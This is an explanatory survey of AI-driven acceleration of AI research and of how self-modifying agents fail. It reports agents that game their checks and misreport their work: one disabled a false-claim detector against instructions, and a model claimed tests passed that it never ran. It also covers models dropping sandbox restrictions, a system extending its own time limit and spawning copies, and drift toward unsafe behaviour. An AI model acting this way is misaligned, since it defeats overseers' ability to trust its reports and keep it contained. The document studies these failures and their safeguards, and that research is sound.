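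Favaro and Clark also tested judgement during research. They found 129 moments at which an Anthropic researcher had made a poor choice, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. For Opus 4.5, which is five months older, the figure was 51%. At 127 other moments, where the human's choice had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Because the 129 moments were selected for the human's poor choices, the rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, and neither shows that Claude has better judgement than the researchers overall.

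### Why code volume is a weak measure

An engineer who merges eight times as much code does less than eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose writing code takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster. By Amdahl's law, the same project now takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 ≈ 0.56 of the original time, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. Thinking, waiting for experiments and talking to colleagues, which used to take the other half of the time, now take nearly nine-tenths of it.

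People also write different code when writing it takes less effort. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years, but no one would have spent that long on it. Such work is useful, though it may not speed up development of the next model. It also adds to the code that people must check, and human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

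Favaro and Clark say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. They give its baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another, although output was already rising in 2025. In March, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI, and the median estimate was about four times as much. The company thinks this estimate is also somewhat too high, partly because developers have overestimated such gains before. METR (2026) also warns that code output is hard to translate into research productivity.

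The amount of code written is a weak measure, but it still carries some information. Thomas Kwa, in one of METR's *Notes*, argues that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents have more than doubled what an individual Anthropic researcher gets done. That is far less than eightfold, but it would be a large change for any research organisation. OpenAI also tracks experiments, and the number per researcher reached a record in August 2026. Its computing power had grown too, so agents can't account for the whole increase.

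### The pretraining-loss record

A measure of the models themselves avoids some of these problems. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Its loss on text it has not seen is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens), summed over N tokens

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Researchers also call this number log-perplexity.

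*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. If these losses are per token, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. He also thinks AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining itself as soon as 2027.

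Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models tested on the same unseen code from OpenAI. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

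This is strong evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved faster in 2026, but it doesn't show why. *gw's Shortform* (2026), written under a pseudonym, offers an explanation that involves no feedback from AI. It suggests that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining and, once it solved the problem, could apply two years of ordinary human research and a large stock of unused computing power all at once. The numbers fit this account fairly well. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.08, as much as the slower line falls in three and a half years. Most of the slow period was therefore even slower than the line suggests, and part of the later speedup may be a return to normal after a stall.

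Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released Anthropic's loss curve and noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

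Reinforcement learning may also explain an acceleration that others attribute to coding agents. Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast in late 2025 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models sped up similarly in 2024, when agents were too weak to help much. OpenAI had just introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. If AI research assistance were already compounding, one would expect a company's progress to speed up repeatedly, but each company's progress has sped up only once.

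### A simple model of compounding

Suppose an improvement makes AI research 10% more productive, and each gain leads to r times as much further gain. With r = 0.6, the first 10% leads to another 6%, then 3.6%, then about 2.2%, and so on. The total is

10% + 6% + 3.6% + … = 10% / (1 − 0.6) = 25%

Adding percentages like this is approximate, but close enough for small gains. The feedback multiplies the original improvement by two and a half and then dies out. Progress continues only if something else, such as more staff or chips, keeps supplying new gains.

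With r = 1.1, each round adds more than the one before (10%, 11%, 12.1% and so on), and the total keeps growing until something outside the formula limits it. Changes in r therefore matter most near 1. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total from 20% to 25%, while raising it from 0.9 to 1.1 turns a total of 100% into one that grows without a fixed end.

In practice r is the product of two quantities. The first is the return to research, or how much the software improves when research effort increases. The second is how much research effort increases when the software improves, because better software makes AI researchers more capable or cheaper to run.

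### Forethought's estimate and the current one

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published an analysis for Forethought, a research organisation, of what would happen once AI could do all the work of AI research. If software then became twice as efficient, the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers. Growth would therefore sustain itself if r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles, were above 1. This number has to be estimated from history. For example, the improvement in image-recognition software as its research community grew gave an r of about 1.4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later allowed a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. The evidence slightly favours self-sustaining growth, but r could easily be below 1.

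AI does not yet do all the work, so the current r should be lower. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made a rough estimate. Their reasoning amounts to this:

1. Doubling the efficiency of the software raises a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points.
2. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point.
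3. Doubling software efficiency therefore raises research effort by about 47%, or a little over half a doubling.
4. Software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is about 1.

Multiplying the two quantities gives r ≈ 0.6. For r to reach 1, each ECI point would have to add about 15% to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

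The estimate is fragile. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and it applies to tasks people do, while much research spending goes on computing power. Both errors make r look too large. On the other hand, 9% is an average since early 2025, and the latest models may add more per point than the earlier ones did. Estimates of how fast software improves also vary widely. Keeping everything else the same gives these values:

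| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What it covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining at small scale | 0.2 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining at the largest scale | 0.5 |
| 3 times | Pretraining, the estimate they used | 0.6 |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 1.2 |

The estimate in the last row is above the threshold of 1, but it may be too high, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now more than tripling each year, the same software progress implies a lower return. The data don't show whether the true value is above or below 1. Two members of the team, summarising the work for METR (2026), say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

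### Computing power and slow experiments

Historical estimates may not hold once AI supplies most of the labour, because labour and computing power used to grow together. If AI researchers suddenly became plentiful while the number of chips stayed the same, they would have more ideas than they could test. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model.

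How much this matters depends on whether researchers can make up for missing chips, for example by choosing experiments better or running smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025) investigated this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour can replace computing power fairly easily, which makes an explosion in software progress possible without new chips. In another model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour and computing power have to grow together, which makes such an explosion very unlikely. Data from four companies over a decade are too limited to choose between the two models.

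Some critics also think that past progress makes software research look more productive than it is. Many new methods help only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a change in network design that saves 10% of the computing in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If training runs had stayed small, researchers would have gained little from it. Historical growth in software efficiency therefore depended partly on growth in computing power, which a software-only explosion would lack. Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure progress every few months, and their computing power does not grow much in that time.

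The time each round takes also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that, however large the gains become, growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time per round shrinks towards zero. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. At three months a round, the example with r = 1.1 allows four rounds in its first year, for a total gain of about 46%. Some improvements, such as faster kernels or a better harness, take effect without a new training run, so parts of the loop could run faster.

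Better AI could loosen the limit on computing power by earning money to buy chips and by helping to design them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ran a simple simulation with software research fully automated and 5% of the work automated in other sectors. Output became infinite within six years. The equations must stop describing reality before then, and the result depends on automation spreading quickly enough to get past the bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may speed up only the parts of research that are easy to score. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, so this kind of progress could come in a spurt and then stop.

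### How near full autonomy is

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. In May 2026 Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, estimated a 60% chance that some AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Favaro and Clark nonetheless write that such systems do not exist yet and are not inevitable. They think the most likely outcome is that AI does most of the development work while people still set directions and judge results.

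Forecasters outside the companies were more cautious when METR asked them in August 2025. Experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and better software, would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8%. These forecasts predate most of the evidence from 2026. In interviews for the newsletter The Attack Surface, leading researchers often expected AI to improve itself recursively within a few years, while people in universities were more sceptical.

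The disagreement is partly about the definition of "recursive self-improvement". Some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, which would include AlphaEvolve's 1% reduction in Gemini's training time. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and builds its successor by itself. There is also a substantive disagreement about whether choosing what to work on will slow the rest of the research.

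Favaro and Clark argue that it may not matter much whether AI learns to choose good problems. Big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if people keep choosing the problems, each researcher can direct far more work than before. The counterargument is that the work left to people then limits progress. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a tiny share of what agents write. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. It is also hard to train AI to choose research directions, because nobody knows in advance which ideas will succeed.

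METR's time horizons have risen quickly, but they measure how well models complete tasks that people have specified. The September 2026 survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues found no published system that reliably accelerates. That doesn't rule out acceleration inside the companies, since most published systems keep their model frozen and have far smaller budgets than the companies do. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish more direct evidence, including the share of technical advances that AI produced, which can't be calculated from lines of code or agent-workdays.

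## How self-modification goes wrong and what contains it

Self-modification can go wrong long before a system can build its own successor. An agent can break the code it needs for further edits, raise its score without doing the task, lose safe behaviour while learning something else, or start to pursue a different goal. Researchers have recorded all of these except a deliberate change of goal, which is still mainly theoretical.

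### Agents that break themselves

Gödel Agent sometimes broke the code it used to improve itself, and nearly half of the new agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run could no longer edit code. Such failures are easy to catch and waste only some computing time, because an agent that can't edit files fails its first few tests and Zhang and colleagues discard it.

The damage matters more if the broken version is the only copy or one that people depend on. *MOSS* rewrites an assistant in daily use, so the program that installs new versions runs outside the container it replaces. If the new version doesn't start, the installer can still restore the old one.

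### Raising the score without doing the task

An agent that games its test is harder to catch, because its score goes up. The best-documented case comes from an attempt to make the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents more honest. When a conversation grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without calling the tool. In one log it reported that six Django tests had passed, though it had never run them. Sakana AI notes that such a false report stays in the conversation, so the agent later takes it as evidence that its code works.

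Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 rounds to see whether it could stop its agents from making false claims. They scored each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. An agent could earn up to one point per task for avoiding false claims and, if it avoided them, up to one more for using real tools throughout. One agent averaged 1.67 through honest changes, such as keeping better records of tool use and removing invented results from its output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage, but it had disabled the detection of false claims, against explicit instructions, without solving the problem.

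The gaming agent therefore scored higher than the honest one, and a search that favours high scores would have built on it. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents during editing, and saw more gaming when they left it visible. Agents could still game the score with the checking code hidden, because the measurement relied on something inside the code that they could change.

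Agents can also benefit from mistakes in the scoring. In an early version of STOP, the program that improves its own improver, Zelikman and colleagues had not allowed for answers in an unexpected format, and one rewrite scored an "accuracy" of more than 1,000%. That figure was obviously wrong, but a mistake that produced 95% might have gone unnoticed.

### Safeguards that disappear in a rewrite

Zelikman and colleagues also measured how often a model drops a safeguard when it rewrites code. Their starting program restricted what generated code could do. GPT-4 wrote 10,000 separate improvements to this program, and 0.42% of them appeared to run code without the restriction, compared with 0.12% for GPT-3.5. Warning the models not to touch the safeguard didn't lower the rates, which were 0.46% for GPT-4 and 0.17% for GPT-3.5. The models' comments typically described removing the restriction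 as a gain in efficiency.

These rates look small, but a self-modifying system makes many attempts. If each attempt independently has a 0.42% chance of dropping the safeguard, the chance of at least one such rewrite in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.0042)ⁿ

which is about 34% for 100 attempts and 88% for 500. Selection can then spread the lapse. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce STOP's limits on computing, most of the early programs obeyed them anyway. Programs that ignored the limits scored better, though, so the improver picked those. No model had to intend this for it to become the usual behaviour.

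A better-known case is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. When its experiments ran too long, the system sometimes tried to extend the time limit instead of speeding them up. In one run, it raised the limit from two hours to four, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour. In another run, its code kept launching copies of itself until a person stepped in. A third run filled nearly a terabyte of storage with saved copies of a model.

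Sakana AI's announcement page, *The AI Scientist*, probably overstates what happened when it describes the system as modifying and launching its own execution script. The system seems to have changed a time limit in the experiment code. Editing that code was its job, and nothing in the released instructions told it to leave the limit alone. This looks more like careless task code than self-modification, but it is still a good reason not to put a limit in a file that the agent can edit.

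### Losing safe behaviour as a side effect

An agent can also become less safe even when its improvement at its task is real. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) called this "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve* and tested for it in agents' memories, tools, workflows and weights.

For the memory test, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down general strategies. For the workflow test, a search program spent 20 rounds improving the sequence of steps that Qwen2.5-72B used for short programming exercises. After these ordinary programming tasks, the researchers asked both agents to write harmful code, and later tried adding a reminder to the prompt. They reminded the memory agent to treat its stored strategies as references and make its own decision, and the workflow agent to pay attention to safety.

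| Part changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The percentages don't add up to 100 because some attempts were neither refused nor successful. Each result comes from one model and one method, so the size of the effect could be quite different with others. The memory result may also be partly due to the extra text in the prompt, which was all about completing coding tasks, rather than to any particular lesson.

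The workflow result is easier to explain. The improved workflow generated three answers and selected one, a standard way to write better programs. But the selection step favored detailed, complete answers, which do more harm when the request is harmful.

Changes to the weights had a similar effect. Models trained on coding problems they had set themselves became less safe on every test reported, even when the training data contained nothing harmful. Additional safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training. Changes to memory are easier to undo, at least in principle. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that removing the accumulated memory substantially reduced unsafe behaviour.

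Sometimes a single event makes an agent unsafe. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent over 100 rounds and tested it every ten. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which repeats the memory and tool tests on newer models, explains that agents store interactions that earned good feedback and later retrieve the ones that resemble a new case. In a related test, leading models given such memories chose what had worked before over what the user or the business needed in more than 60% of cases. They never did so without the memories. Because the researchers wrote these memories themselves, the test doesn't show how often such memories would form in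 practice.

In the tool experiment, eight models each did 25 pairs of similar tasks and could reuse a tool from the first task in the second, where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the second attempts were unsafe. This result is harder to interpret because there is no matching figure for agents that write a new tool each time. It mostly shows that the models often wrote or used code insecurely.

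*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced harm from one task to another more carefully. In its example, a user asks for a script to automatically send a project's local settings files to an outside server, and the agent saves this as the standard set-up. Many tasks later, somebody asks for the standard scripts in a new copy of the project, and the agent includes the upload. Without the saved skill, the agent handles the same request safely.

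To test this systematically, the researchers gave agents sequences of 18 learning tasks, nine malicious and nine harmless but related, followed by three harmless tasks in a new session. Only the skill library survived from one task to the next. They tested 21 combinations of four agents and several methods of writing skills. Every combination wrote unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the new session. Most agents would meet a far smaller share of malicious tasks, so these results describe an attack and don't show how often ordinary use would produce unsafe skills.

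Mao and colleagues then added two checks. First, a model examines each new skill and deletes the unsafe parts. Later, the harness favours useful, low-risk skills and retires those linked to harm. Harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, equivalent to a drop from 16 tasks in 75 to three. The deletions also removed some useful steps. A gentler version replays harmless tasks before it accepts a deletion. It cut harm by 16.0 points and kept usefulness within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent.

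### When an agent would keep its goals

The refund-granting agent drifted towards a new aim without choosing it. Whether an agent would deliberately change its own goal is a separate question. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied it mathematically. Their agent has a utility function u, which gives every outcome a value between 0 and 1, and it can replace this function or its own way of choosing actions at any time. It picks the option with the highest expected total:

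V = E[ Σ γᵏ u(outcomeₖ) ], summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The discount factor γ (gamma) makes later outcomes count for less. With γ = 0.9, an endless series of outcomes each worth 1 has a total value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Suppose a chess-playing agent gets 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and wins 60% of its games. It finds that it could rewrite its goal so that every outcome counts as 1. After that it would have no reason to play well and would win, say, 5% of games. What it does depends on how it judges the two options:

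| How the agent judges the future | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present goal, expecting its play to change | 6 | 0.5 | Keep |
| By whatever goal it will have then | 6 | 10 | Rewrite |
| By its present goal, without expecting its play to change | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |

An agent that judges outcomes by its present goal and foresees the effects of a rewrite has good reason to keep that goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it also chooses optimally by the original goal. It can still make useful changes, such as speeding up its code. An agent that judges outcomes by its future goals will always do at least as well by its own standard if it changes its goal so that every outcome counts as success. An agent that doesn't foresee the effects of a rewrite might damage itself by accident.

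An agent that protects its goal will resist correction if its designers specified the wrong one. The theorem also doesn't stop an agent from interfering with the information it uses to judge success. The chess agent would refuse to rewrite its goal but might alter the chess program so that it reports wins. That is closer to what happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where an agent corrupted the measurement without changing its assigned objective.

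Several of the theorem's assumptions fail for trained language models. A model has no separate utility function that someone could read or replace, and its apparent goals can vary with the prompt. It doesn't choose optimally, and it can't reliably predict how a new memory or a training run will change its behaviour. In most current systems, a search program outside the model selects which version survives by comparing scores. The theorem is a poor guide to what today's agents will do. It is more useful as a warning to designers about letting new versions set the standard by which the system judges them.

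### What each safeguard catches

No single safeguard covers all of these failures.

| Safeguard | What it helps with | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation in a sandbox | Damage to other computers and data | Gaming inside the sandbox |
| Time and resource limits | Runaway processes and costs | Harmful changes that are quick and cheap |
| Logged changes | Finding out what changed and when | Anything that nobody looks for |
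| Rollback | Versions that turn out to be broken or harmful | Damage that nobody notices or that lies outside the saved version |
| Held-out tests | Changes that suit only the tasks used in the search | Harm that the tests don't measure |
| Human approval | Changes that look wrong to a reader | Changes that look harmless, or too many to read |
| An evaluator the system can't edit | Direct tampering with the scoring | Faults in the measure itself |

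Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents in sandboxes with strict time limits and restricted network access. This contained the agents but did not prevent the false claims, because the gaming took place entirely inside the sandbox. The researchers found the gaming in the logs, but only because someone was suspicious enough to look. The archive linked each agent to the exact changes that had produced it, so they could see how the perfect score had come about.

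Isolation may also cover only part of the system. *MOSS* tests new versions in containers without access to users' data, but the coding agent that writes those versions runs directly on the host computer, with network access, because its work requires both. A successful attack on that agent would bypass the containers.

Rollback in *MOSS* has a similar gap, because it restores the old program but leaves the assistant's memories and conversations unchanged. This keeps users' data, but also anything harmful that the failed version added. The results of Mao and colleagues suggest that a rollback is incomplete if it ignores memories and skills, but reverting those too would discard good lessons along with the bad ones.

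Held-out tests can't guarantee honesty either. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues kept the test tasks away from the agents but warn that this doesn't eliminate gaming of the training score. A hidden test can reveal the gaming afterwards if the trick doesn't work there, but if the hidden tasks use the same faulty detector, the agent that disabled it would get full marks again. A held-out set of bug reports would also have missed the fall in refusals from 99.4% to 54.4%, since none of the tasks would have asked for harmful code. Safety needs its own tests, and people have to repeat them after each retained change. Even then, the tests can miss problems such as an attack listed in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), which plants a memory that stays dormant until a trigger appears.

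Human approval works best on changes that are obviously wrong, such as removing a safeguard. But few reviewers would have objected to a workflow that writes three answers and selects one.

### Fixed evaluators and the limits they set

A search that let each new version grade itself would be like the chess agent that judges by its future goals. It would tend to favour lenient graders over better agents. A fixed evaluator prevents this, but it should also collect its own evidence. A log of tool use is more trustworthy if the program that runs the tools writes it, outside the agent's code, than if the agent can alter it.

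A fixed evaluator has its own drawbacks. If it uses a bad measure, the agent can't correct it and will keep optimising for it, even when the results clearly show the fault. One task for hyperagents was to predict which papers a conference would accept, and Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent trained on past decisions will reproduce the reviewers' biases and may amplify them. They acknowledge that a fixed evaluator and a fixed rule for choosing parents make experiments safer and more stable but prevent full self-modification. Their suggestions for further work include letting agents change both.

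There is little sign so far that letting agents change how they are selected and evaluated would be worth the risk. Hyperagents that could edit the rule for choosing parents did no better with it than with the rule people had designed. Letting agents edit the evaluator would be more dangerous, and it would make the results harder to interpret, because a higher score could mean a better agent or an easier test. A more cautious option is to let an agent propose new tests while people decide, between runs, which ones to adopt. This slows the system down but still allows the tests to improve. Zhang and colleagues' earlier paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine suggests going further and adding an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest of the system and stop it.

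### Whether people can keep up

Every arrangement of this kind depends on people having time to review what the system does. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues worry that self-modifying systems could evolve much faster than people can audit them, and that today's safeguards may then become impractical. Zelikman and colleagues partly address this worry by arguing that changes to a harness are easier to interpret than changes to a model. For example, the ways models disabled STOP's safeguard were easy to detect.

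Both points are right, and how much they matter depends on the number of changes. At 15 minutes each, the 80 edits in a Darwin Gödel Machine run would take 20 hours to review, while 10,000 edits would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Review takes much less time if people check only the changes they intend to use. Six edits separated the best SWE-bench agent from the original, and nobody has to read the branches the search abandoned, as long as they stayed inside the sandbox.

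Reviewers also can't always predict a change's effects by reading it. They can see that a patch removes a safeguard, but they can't tell from a list of sensible coding strategies that it will make the model stop refusing harmful requests. For that kind of damage, a readable harness change has little advantage over retraining, because people have to test the agent's behaviour either way.
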